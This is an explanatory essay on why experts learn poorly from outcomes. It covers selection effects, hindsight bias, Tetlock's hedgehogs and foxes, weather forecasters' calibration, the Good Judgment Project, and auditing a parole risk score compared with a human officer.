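Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, and 700 of them would do well. A selector who draws names from a hat can expect this:

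| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Rejected | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| All applicants | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The selector has no skill and turned away 560 people who would have succeeded. But the selector sees only the top row, where 70% of the people chosen succeeded, so the record looks respectable.

A skilled selector gets a better record, but not dramatically so. The next table compares four selectors who each hire the 200 applicants they rate highest. It assumes that ratings and performance both follow bell curves. Two of the correlations with job performance come from Kuncel and colleagues, who found .28 for experts and .40 for formulas applied to new applicants.

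| Selector | Correlation of ratings with performance | Successes among 200 hired | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse than chance | −.10 | 130 | 570 |
| Names from a hat | 0 | 140 | 560 |
| Typical expert | .28 | 166 | 534 |
| Typical formula | .40 | 175 | 525 |

Even the selector who slightly favours weaker applicants sees almost two successes for every failure. The expert's hires succeed 83% of the time, but recognising this as impressive requires knowing that random choice would have given 70%, and the selector can't work that out without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done. Someone who knew the 70% figure and filled five posts a year would still need about ten years of hiring before the expert's lead over random choice exceeded twice its standard error.

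The selector could instead check whether the hires with the highest ratings did better than the others. This comparison is weak too, because everyone hired had a high rating. Under the same assumptions, ratings that correlate .28 with performance among all applicants correlate only about .14 among the 200 hired.

Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that being chosen can itself help people succeed. Suppose the firm trains its new staff, and half of those who would otherwise have failed now succeed. The selector with the hat now sees 170 successes out of 200, or 85%, which is better than the expert's record without training. Following up the rejected applicants would mislead the firm further. If they got no such training elsewhere, 70% of them would succeed, and the 15-point gap would look like proof of good judgement. To separate the selector's skill from the effect of the training, the firm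 would have to hire some applicants regardless of their ratings and train them in the same way.

Some decisions have the opposite effect and make a good forecast look wrong. If a psychologist at a suicide-prevention centre rates a caller as high risk and sends help, and the caller survives, nobody can tell whether the rating was mistaken or the help worked.

Explicit models are vulnerable to these problems too. Burgess built his parole table using only men whom a board had chosen to release, so it contained no information about how the others would have behaved. A formula fitted to a firm's past hires likewise contains no information about how rejected applicants would have performed. Formulas start to have an advantage over experts at the later steps, because a formula's forecasts are definite and stay on record.

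### Forecasts too vague to check

Many experts never state a forecast separately from the decision they make. A parole board that releases a prisoner has not said whether it puts the risk of a new offence at 5% or 40%. If the prisoner offends again, the board can't tell whether it misjudged the risk or accepted a risk it had judged correctly.

Political experts often make forecasts in words that fit any result. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives the example of a warning that, all else being equal, a certain policy might lead to a certain outcome. All else is never equal outside a laboratory, so the expert can always point to something that changed. "Might happen" can also mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.81 on the first reading and 0.01 on the second. An expert who can choose the reading afterwards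 will find few mistakes to learn from.

Audiences don't usually check experts' forecasts either. According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock thought that most people lack the means to track the forecasts they hear, or don't think it worth the trouble. They judge experts by affiliation, fame and the amount of detail in their scenarios, which may even go with lower accuracy. In his study of political experts, those who appeared more in the media tended to be more overconfident.

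### Remembering the forecast

People who do make a clear forecast may misremember it once they know the result, a tendency now known as hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on this bias.

Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The students gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group did so without knowing how the war ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of the four groups had false information. These were the average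 probabilities:

| Outcome | Readers who did not know the result | Readers who believed this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the actual outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons like the four in the table, people who believed the outcome had happened judged it more likely. Its probability rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and its odds roughly doubled. The odds rose more for more surprising outcomes.

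The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. The passage included a statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who did not know who had won.

This experiment alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After another Gurkha victory, this person would be right to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances above 50%. The mistake would be to believe that they had held the new estimate all along.

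Fischhoff tested for that mistake in two more experiments. In one, 80 students learned an outcome and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. On average, they gave the outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Telling people to disregard the outcome therefore removed very little of its effect.

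These experiments compare different groups of people, but Fischhoff also describes one that followed the same people over time. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

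That error hid evidence that people should have been less sure of their forecasts. Too many of the events they had originally called very unlikely did happen, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Fischhoff concluded that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their own beliefs very weakly, and so find little reason to change them.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found hindsight bias when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people, but Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find it and suggested that the original paper has low replicability. The figure of about ten points is therefore uncertain. The evidence from people's memories of their own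 forecasts is more relevant to experts, and it comes from more than the 1972 study. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. According to CXO Advisory, they also remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than they had been.

Tetlock found that experts remembered their forecasts somewhat more accurately when they thought through how events might have gone differently. But experts who imagined several alternative histories gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%. A written record of the original forecasts is a simpler way to avoid misremembering them.

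### How far experts changed their minds

Experts can know both what they forecast and what happened, and still not change the belief behind the forecast. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalled watching political advisers during Gorbachev's rise and the end of the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was dangerous, conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and both sides explained their mistakes away.

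To measure this resistance, Tetlock asked some of the experts in his long-running study to commit themselves beforehand. Each expert stated how likely their own view of a situation was to be correct, how likely an event was if that view was correct, and how likely the event was if a rival view was correct. Bayes's rule then gives the confidence the expert should have after the event:

new confidence = (old confidence × chance of the event if the view is right) ÷ (overall chance of the event)

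Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that a regime is too rigid to reform. The analyst thinks a reforming leader has a 20% chance of lasting five years if the regime is too rigid, and a 70% chance if it can reform. The overall chance that the leader lasts is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 30%. If the leader does last, the analyst's confidence that the regime is too rigid should fall to 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or 53%, a drop of 27 percentage points. An analyst who later reports 70% confidence has moved 10 points, or 37% of the required drop.

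Many experts made a mistake before any event had occurred. Collins explains that they almost always calculated the chance of an event as if their own view were certain to be correct. The analyst in the example would have given the leader a 20% chance of lasting instead of 30%, despite believing that the rival view had a one in five chance of being right.

The size of the later shift depended on how the experts thought. Tetlock placed them on a scale between two types named after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many smaller things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the more accurate forecasters. CXO Advisory gives the average shifts, as a share of what Bayes's rule required:

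| | After a forecast that proved wrong | After a forecast that proved right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

Some hedgehogs even became more confident after being wrong. Foxes moved too little as well, but by about the same proportion in both directions.

This difference matters more as outcomes accumulate. Suppose the analyst in the example meets two such tests, and that one reforming leader lasts and the next one falls. Applying the average shifts gives these levels of confidence:

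| | At the start | After the first leader lasts | After the second leader falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 80% | 53% | 75% |
| Fox | 80% | 64% | 75% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 75% | 86% |

Together, the two events are slight evidence against the analyst's view, and the fox's final confidence is close to what Bayes's rule gives. The hedgehog treats the same mixed record as support and becomes more confident. Over a long career of hits and misses, a hedgehog could therefore grow steadily surer of a theory that the record does not favour.

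### "Almost right" and "wrong only on timing"

Experts whose forecasts failed usually had an explanation. Tetlock sorted these into seven defences, which CXO Advisory lists. For an expert who had predicted the fall of a government within five years, they would run roughly as follows:

- The test was unfair, perhaps because the conditions for the forecast never arose.
- An unlikely shock from outside changed everything.
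- The government very nearly fell.
- It will fall, only later than predicted.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to have known.
- It was the right mistake to make, since the danger was worth overstating.
- It was just bad luck.

Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes.

Several of the defences can be reasonable, because a single outcome is often weak evidence. If an event that an expert thought 90% likely doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show that the expert was wrong. How much an outcome should count depends on how much its probability differs between the rival views. Suppose the analyst had put the leader's chance of lasting at 40% on one view and 50% on the other. The leader's survival should then have lowered the analyst's confidence in the first view only from 80% to 76%.

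A near miss can also be informative. In 1995, Quebec voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. An expert who had predicted secession was wrong, but the narrow margin fits a theory of strong separatist feeling better than it fits a forecast of an easy win for Canadian unity.

The defence about timing is also partly valid. Suppose that under one theory a government has a 10% chance of falling each year, and under another it has a 2% chance. Someone who began with 80% confidence in the first theory should still be 72% confident in it after five quiet years. The expert can therefore reasonably keep believing that the government is fragile, but should be somewhat less sure of it. If the forecast has no deadline, the expert can go on using this defence indefinitely.

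These points don't excuse the hedgehogs' 19%. The required shift was calculated from probabilities the experts had stated themselves, so it already took account of how weak the evidence was. An expert who thought an event would prove little could have given it similar chances under both views, and Bayes's rule would then have required almost no change. Experts may fairly reply that they learned something relevant later, such as how close a vote had been, or that they had filled in the original numbers hastily. But if hedgehogs had only thought that single events prove little, they should have moved just as little after a success, and they moved 80% of the required shift.

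The experts also applied the defences unevenly. Collins notes that they often claimed credit for their own near misses, but almost none of them argued that a rival's failed forecast should be forgiven because the event had nearly happened. They also demanded better evidence for findings that contradicted their views than for those that supported them. Foxes admitted this reluctantly, while hedgehogs defended it, arguing that established knowledge deserves protection from weak challenges. This principle is sensible because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be an error, but it does not justify resisting good evidence as firmly as bad. Hedgehogs were less responsive than foxes to the quality of the contrary evidence.

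Tetlock tested whether the defences could explain the hedgehogs' poor accuracy. He adjusted the scores to give partial credit for near misses, to allow for harder questions, to excuse mistakes on the safe side and to reward bold forecasts that came true. Hedgehogs had more near misses, so partial credit for these narrowed the gap, but only implausibly generous credit closed it. Some hedgehogs argued that the study was too short to reveal the long-term trends they had identified. But their theories contradicted one another, so at most a few could have been right.

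Tetlock and colleagues have since proposed that rival schools of thought negotiate such bets before the events, with public scorecards to give them a reason to accept the results. If both sides have agreed on the deadline and on what would count as a near miss, neither can later excuse a failed forecast with a defence it would reject from the other.

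## When feedback does improve forecasters

Weather forecasters should learn from outcomes if any experts do, because they avoid most of the obstacles that keep parole boards and political analysts from learning. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has put a number on record, and two days later everyone knows whether it rained. The forecast also has no effect on the weather, whereas a hiring decision determines which applicants get a chance to succeed.

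### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. The event is precisely defined as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at the official rain gauge. Forecasters typically cover three 12-hour periods per shift, such as tonight, tomorrow and tomorrow night, so they soon have hundreds of outcomes to learn from.

*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reports that weather forecasters' probabilities for rain and temperature were well calibrated. Some of the figures come from an earlier report, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973), in which two experienced forecasters in Denver gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. Over 132 forecasts,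 the 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. By comparison, the COVID-19 crowd's 90% ranges contained the number of cases two weeks ahead only 55% of the time.

This skill did not extend to every kind of forecast. Two other Denver forecasters estimated the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width. They gave an average of 60% for five-degree ranges and 80% for nine-degree ranges, but were right only 46% and 66% of the time. With only two people in each group, the difference may reflect the people rather than the task. But 14 forecasters in St. Louis also had trouble with an unfamiliar question, the chance of rain anywhere in the city's area. In 59 of 770 cases, they put this chance lower than the chance of rain at a single gauge, which is impossible.

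Forecasters also had help from an explicit model called PEATMOS, which combined a physical simulation of the atmosphere with statistics on the weather that had followed similar simulations. Murphy and Winkler asked 15 forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle for the chance of rain before and after they saw the model's figure. The forecasters' estimates hardly changed, so they were evidently not just copying the model's probabilities. In Seattle their average went from 34.9% to 35.1%, although the model's average was 42.8%. The model was slightly more accurate than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly less accurate in Seattle.

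These studies don't prove that seeing outcomes made the forecasters calibrated. They measured how good experienced forecasters were without testing whether they had improved, and nobody compared them with forecasters who never learned whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler credited the Denver results to the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology.

### Training in calibration

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of feedback. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each, choosing between two answers and stating how likely they were to be right. After each session, an experimenter discussed with them a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they had been right. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback.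 A three-session version had the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed well calibrated on some tasks before training.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave each participant a statistical summary of 200 results, showing how overconfident that person had been. Psychologists call this performance feedback, as distinct from the outcome feedback used in the cue-learning experiments.

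Stone and Opel (2000) compared performance feedback with teaching people about the subject in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. They then randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first received performance feedback: an experimenter spent a few minutes discussing each student's calibration graph with them and advised against unjustified extreme probabilities. The second heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the art of each period, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides. The table shows their results before and after. The discrimination index is higher when a student's probabilities better separate the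 two periods, and its maximum is .25.

| Group | Slides | Correct answers | Overconfidence, in points | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | .048 → .039 |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 | .106 → .116 |
| Art history lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | .054 → .092 |
| Art history lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 | .109 → .141 |
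| Neither | Hard | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | .055 → .056 |
| Neither | Easy | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 | .112 → .135 |

Performance feedback reduced the students' overconfidence but did not help them tell the periods apart. The lecture did, at least on the hard slides (on the easy ones, the group without any training improved almost as much). But the lecture also made students more overconfident on the easy slides, where their accuracy rose by 7 points and their confidence by 14. This is worrying for professions that teach their members a lot about the subject but seldom tell them how well calibrated they are.

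The students who received performance feedback improved mainly by avoiding 0% and 100%. Avoiding these extremes helps people who are overconfident, but it doesn't require any better sense of which answers are right. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), found the same limitation among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial course of three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges for the populations of cities, and underconfident when they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Afterwards their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements, apparently because the course had taught them to be less sure of everything.

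### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a competing team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) credited the project's success to training, teamwork and the selection of the best forecasters.

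The project assigned people at random to training or no training, and to working alone or in online teams of about 15. The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where they could, and to beware of overconfidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years. They counted a forecast as right if the outcome that the forecaster considered most likely was the one that happened:

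| Group | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly reduced overconfidence, while teamwork mostly improved accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters did between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years on the Brier score, which reflects both. In the best year, the average score was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are not comparable with the Brier scores in Burgess's table. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

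Each year the project also moved the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. People at the top of a ranking have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so their scores should fall back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that the superforecasters' scores did not fall back, two years in a row. Much of their lead was therefore presumably due to skill, although working with equally able teammates may also have helped.

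These benefits are disputed. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data with a statistical model of each person's underlying ability, and argued that Mellers and colleagues had drawn the wrong conclusions because they had not controlled for other influences. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the forecasters then chose which questions to answer and how often to revise their answers. Someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline has seen more news than someone who answered once in the first month. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones 1.9. If training mainly makes people revise their forecasts more often, it improves the forecasts without making anyone a better judge of the same evidence. Chang and colleagues' own estimates suggest that extra revisions accounted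 for about a fifth of the training effect in the first and third years, with no clear sign of this in the other two.

### Whether the outcomes themselves helped

All the forecasters saw their Brier scores, which the project updated each time a question closed, and most could see their rank on a leaderboard. Every group received this feedback, so the experiment can't directly measure its effect. If people had learned from it, though, those with more experience should have been more accurate.

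They were not. Chang and colleagues compared veterans with newcomers who had the same training and faced the same year's questions:

| | Newcomers' Brier score | Veterans' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Second year, no training | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Second year, training | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Third year, no training | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Third year, training | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The veterans had lost their best members to the superforecaster teams, but removing the top 2% of a group should worsen its average by only about 0.004. Moore and colleagues likewise found that forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. It is unclear whether calibration improved within each year, because they report in one place that it did and in another that they found no evidence of it.

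This may be partly because the forecasters had too few outcomes to learn from. The average forecaster answered 65 questions. For someone who is right about 63% of the time, the hit rate over 65 questions has a standard error of 6 points, so a person who was 4 points overconfident could not have noticed it from their own record. Detecting a bias that small would have taken almost 600 questions. A weather forecaster can make that many forecasts in a year or two. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered 200 questions in a single session, which was enough to reveal a large bias.

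Even untrained people working alone were only 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 12 for the experts in Tetlock's earlier study. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback and knowing that the forecasts would be scored both mattered. The second explanation fits the data better, because the forecasters were well calibrated from the start, before they had seen many outcomes. The questions were also shorter-term, staying open for 114 days on average, while Tetlock's experts often looked years ahead. In his study, people making short-term forecasts outside their own field were only about 3 points overconfident, while experts making long-term forecasts within their field were overconfident by more than 20.

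The tournament is therefore good evidence that a short course improves people's forecasts and that some people reliably forecast better than others. It provides little evidence that people improve by seeing whether their forecasts come true.

### Feedback that lowers performance

Outside forecasting, feedback often helps. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 comparisons (23,663 observations) between people who received information about their performance and people who did not. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which puts a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance.

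If feedback always produced the same gain of 0.41, roughly one in ten comparisons would still come out negative by chance, given their average size of about 39 observations. A third were negative, which is far more than chance would explain, so some kinds of feedback must do harm.

Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), argue that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs a person's attention. Feedback about the task can help people do it better, while feedback that makes them think about themselves distracts them and stirs up emotions that get in the way. Consistent with this, feedback helped less when it contained praise or harsh criticism. It also helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar, as difficult forecasts are. Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with clear goals, which increased its benefit on average, but goals can also backfire, as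 they did for the students who predicted share prices.

The figure of 0.41 is a reason not to assume that an organisation's forecasts will improve once it starts sending its experts their scores. It is not an estimate of how much feedback improves forecasts, because these studies cover many kinds of performance.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often very good. In 2009 they published a joint article on when an expert's intuition deserves trust, and they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had adequate practice in it, with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance.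 A good poker player, for example, loses many hands, but the odds stay the same and can be learned.

Robin Hogarth, who had worked with Einhorn on why people trust their own judgement, distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, the outcomes people see are an accurate guide to the cases they will have to judge, while in a wicked one, outcomes are missing, late or misleading. Hogarth's example was a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing in between, and so spread the disease. Because the predictions kept coming true, the doctor learned the wrong lesson despite plenty of practice and clear feedback.

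Weather, parole and long-term politics differ on all these points:

| | Rain tomorrow | Breaking parole | Politics ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | High | Moderate, and rates change over time | Low or unknown |
| Practice | Several forecasts per shift, with outcomes in two days | Many cases, but outcomes take months or years and may never reach the board | A few rounds in a career |
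| Accuracy of the picture that outcomes give | Good | Poor, because only released prisoners can break parole | Mixed, because outcomes are public but experts dispute what they prove |

Rain forecasting meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgement, because rain is regular enough to predict and forecasters can learn from feedback. The feedback is also prompt and clear, which makes it a kind environment. Parole outcomes are regular enough for Burgess's simple table to separate good risks from bad ones, but parole boards get little usable feedback. Better feedback might help them, as it may have helped the untrained people who matched the accuracy of the risk tool COMPAS. A board could at least record a probability of reoffending for each prisoner it releases and check the results every year.

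Slow feedback is enough to keep analysts from learning to make good ten-year political forecasts. An analyst who starts at 30 sees the first results at 40, after ten years of making further forecasts without knowing whether the early ones were any good. A single surprise can also spoil many forecasts at once. Someone who was sure in 1985 that the Soviet Union would last might have made 20 forecasts that depended on it, and all 20 would have failed. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) proves that forecasters who know all the earlier outcomes each time they make a forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. A poor record on a batch of long-term forecasts may therefore reflect one large mistake rather than general overconfidence.

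The Good Judgment Project gave political forecasters quick, clear feedback by asking precise questions that closed within months, instead of asking for vague predictions about the distant future. The forecasters still didn't measurably improve with experience, which suggests that such feedback is not enough when there are only a few dozen varied questions to learn from.

Kahneman and Klein's account can become circular, because whenever experts do badly, someone can say that the environment was not regular enough. Avoiding this requires a measure of regularity that does not depend on the experts, such as how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the same cues (Re in the lens model). A formula may find a pattern that is real but too weak for people to notice. Kahneman and Klein accepted that where patterns are this weak, a formula fitted to many past cases is likely to do better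 than an expert's intuition.

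## What can be checked in a model and what can be checked in an expert

Suppose a parole board has two estimates of a prisoner's chance of reoffending within two years, one from a risk score and one from an experienced parole officer, and both are 55%. The prisoner's lawyer thinks this is too high. How effectively the lawyer can challenge an estimate depends on whether it came from the score or the officer.

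### Auditing a small model

The score in this invented example uses three cues, with weights that come from the records of 400 former prisoners:

risk = 10% + 5 points per previous conviction (up to six) + 15 points if under 25 + 10 points if no job is waiting

The prisoner is 23, has four previous convictions and has no job to go to. The board refuses parole at 50% or more.

An auditor would start by reproducing the figure: 10 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 55. If the official printout gave 60%, either someone had made a mistake or the software contained a rule missing from the published formula.

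The auditor next compares the input data with the court file and finds that a clerk entered one conviction twice. With the correct count of three convictions, the risk is 50%, still just enough for a refusal.

Then the auditor asks where each weight came from. The 15 points for being under 25 come from the original records, in which 45 of 100 people under 25 reoffended (45%), compared with 90 of 300 older people with similar convictions and job prospects (30%). With so few young people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points. A critic might add that the police were targeting young offenders in those years and that the weight should be 5. The auditor can work out the effect of that change without settling whether the critic is right. This prisoner's risk would fall to 40%, and the board would release him. The forecast for everyone else under 25 would also fall by 10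 points, and no other forecast would change. The public dispute over when AI will automate coding has involved similar arguments about particular terms and their values.

Changing one thing at a time shows how much the decision depends on each part of the score:

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None (three convictions) | 50% |
| One conviction fewer | 45% |
| Job waiting | 40% |
| Aged 25 instead of 23 | 35% |
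| Age weight of 4 | 39% |
| Age weight of 26 | 61% |

These figures describe only the formula. Prisoners with jobs waiting may differ from the rest in other ways, so the table doesn't show that finding a prisoner a job would cut his risk by 10 points.

The auditor can also test the score on new cases, such as 200 people whom the board released before it adopted the score. (Once the board refuses parole at 50%, it stops seeing outcomes for people above that line.) Suppose the results are:

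| Forecast | People | Expected to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 60 | 9 | 8 |
| 25–35% | 80 | 24 | 25 |
| 40–50% | 40 | 18 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The low forecasts were about right, but the high ones were too high. Splitting the cases by age suggests that the score adds too much for being young. For the 150 older people, the forecasts averaged 27%, and 25% reoffended. For the 50 people under 25, the forecasts averaged 45%, but only 30% reoffended. If the score were correct, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Without the 15 points added for age, the forecasts for the younger group would have averaged exactly 30%.

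Finally, the auditor refits the score. Being under 25 added 15 points among the original 100 young people and nothing among the new 50, an average of 10 points over all 150. With that weight, the prisoner's risk is 45% and he goes free. The new weight is still uncertain enough that the critic's figure of 5 points could be right. It also needs testing on further cases, because the auditor used these 200 to fit it.

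### Auditing an expert

The lawyer can tell the parole officer about the duplicated conviction too. The officer might lower the forecast to 50%, or keep it at 55% and say that three convictions are as worrying as four. Either answer could be sincere, and no one can calculate which one follows from the officer's original reasoning.

A track record is easier to check, provided the officer wrote down probabilities. The board could sort 200 of the officer's old forecasts into the same table, split them by age and find the same excess for young prisoners. Correcting it is harder, because an officer who is told to subtract ten points for anyone under 25 may forget, or may do it but also start judging convictions differently.

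Past accuracy is a good guide to which forecasters to trust. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 990 cases in which a member of the Good Judgment Project forecast in two successive seasons. Accuracy in one season correlated .70 with accuracy in the next. Their accuracy measure also rewarded people for answering more questions, so part of this correlation may reflect steady diligence. Past accuracy was a weaker guide to single forecasts, correlating only .13 with whether a particular forecast beat those of the crowd.

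The board can check an officer's consistency by giving the officer old files again with the names removed. If the old and new forecasts correlate .64, random variation alone limits the officer's accuracy to 80% (the square root of .64) of what it would be with perfect consistency. This check doesn't detect errors the officer makes consistently.

How sure the officer feels is not much use. Kahneman and Klein agreed that subjective experience is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

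*Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, a paper on investment analysts by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, cited the argument that experts who have to turn vague opinions into explicit quantities make their thinking available for others to test. An outsider can also work out how much weight an expert gives each factor without asking the expert. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in standard reports, then calculated from the ratings how each broker had used the factors. Both brokers often let the importance of one factor depend on the level of another. Slovic thought the technique might give experts insight into their own methods that they didn't already have.

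### Whether people know their own weights

Researchers have tested that assumption by comparing how much people say each cue mattered to them with the weights that a regression estimates from their judgements. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, reviews the results, which are mostly discouraging. People tend to overstate the weight they give to minor cues and understate the weight they give to the most important ones. In a 1987 study by Brehmer and Brehmer, some people could not name the cue that had influenced them most. Doctors studied by Evans, Harries and Dean in 1995 listed more cues than had significant weight in their judgements. Evans and colleagues suggested that the doctors were listing cues they had been trained to look for.

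Suppose convictions account for 60% of the weight in the parole officer's forecasts, age for 30% and having a job for 10%, but the officer reports weights of 40%, 33% and 27%. A lawyer who trusts the reported weights will work hard to find the prisoner a job, but the job will hardly change the forecast.

Having experts think aloud as they work doesn't solve the problem. Einhorn and colleagues found in 1979 that a regression predicted doctors' judgements better than models built from what the doctors said. People do know something about their weights, though. Reilly and Doherty introduced a method in 1992 in which participants look for their own set of weights among other people's. Participants pick out their own far more often than they would by chance.

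*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives .40 to .70 as the usual correlation between reported and fitted weights. But correlations can miss the flattening that Rolison describes. In the example, the officer's true and reported weights correlate above .99 because they are in the same order with similar relative spacing.

The best evidence that people know more about how they weigh cues than earlier studies suggested comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They argue that those studies underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs every cue, when many people use shortcuts such as looking only at the most important one. In their experiments, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and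 then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including models of shortcuts. Only 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum.

Reported and fitted weights correlated .80 and .86 on average in the two studies of homes, and .57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to .75 and .82. Other people who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at guessing the weights, which suggests that the participants did not simply infer their weights from their own behaviour. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of .44 for the home studies.

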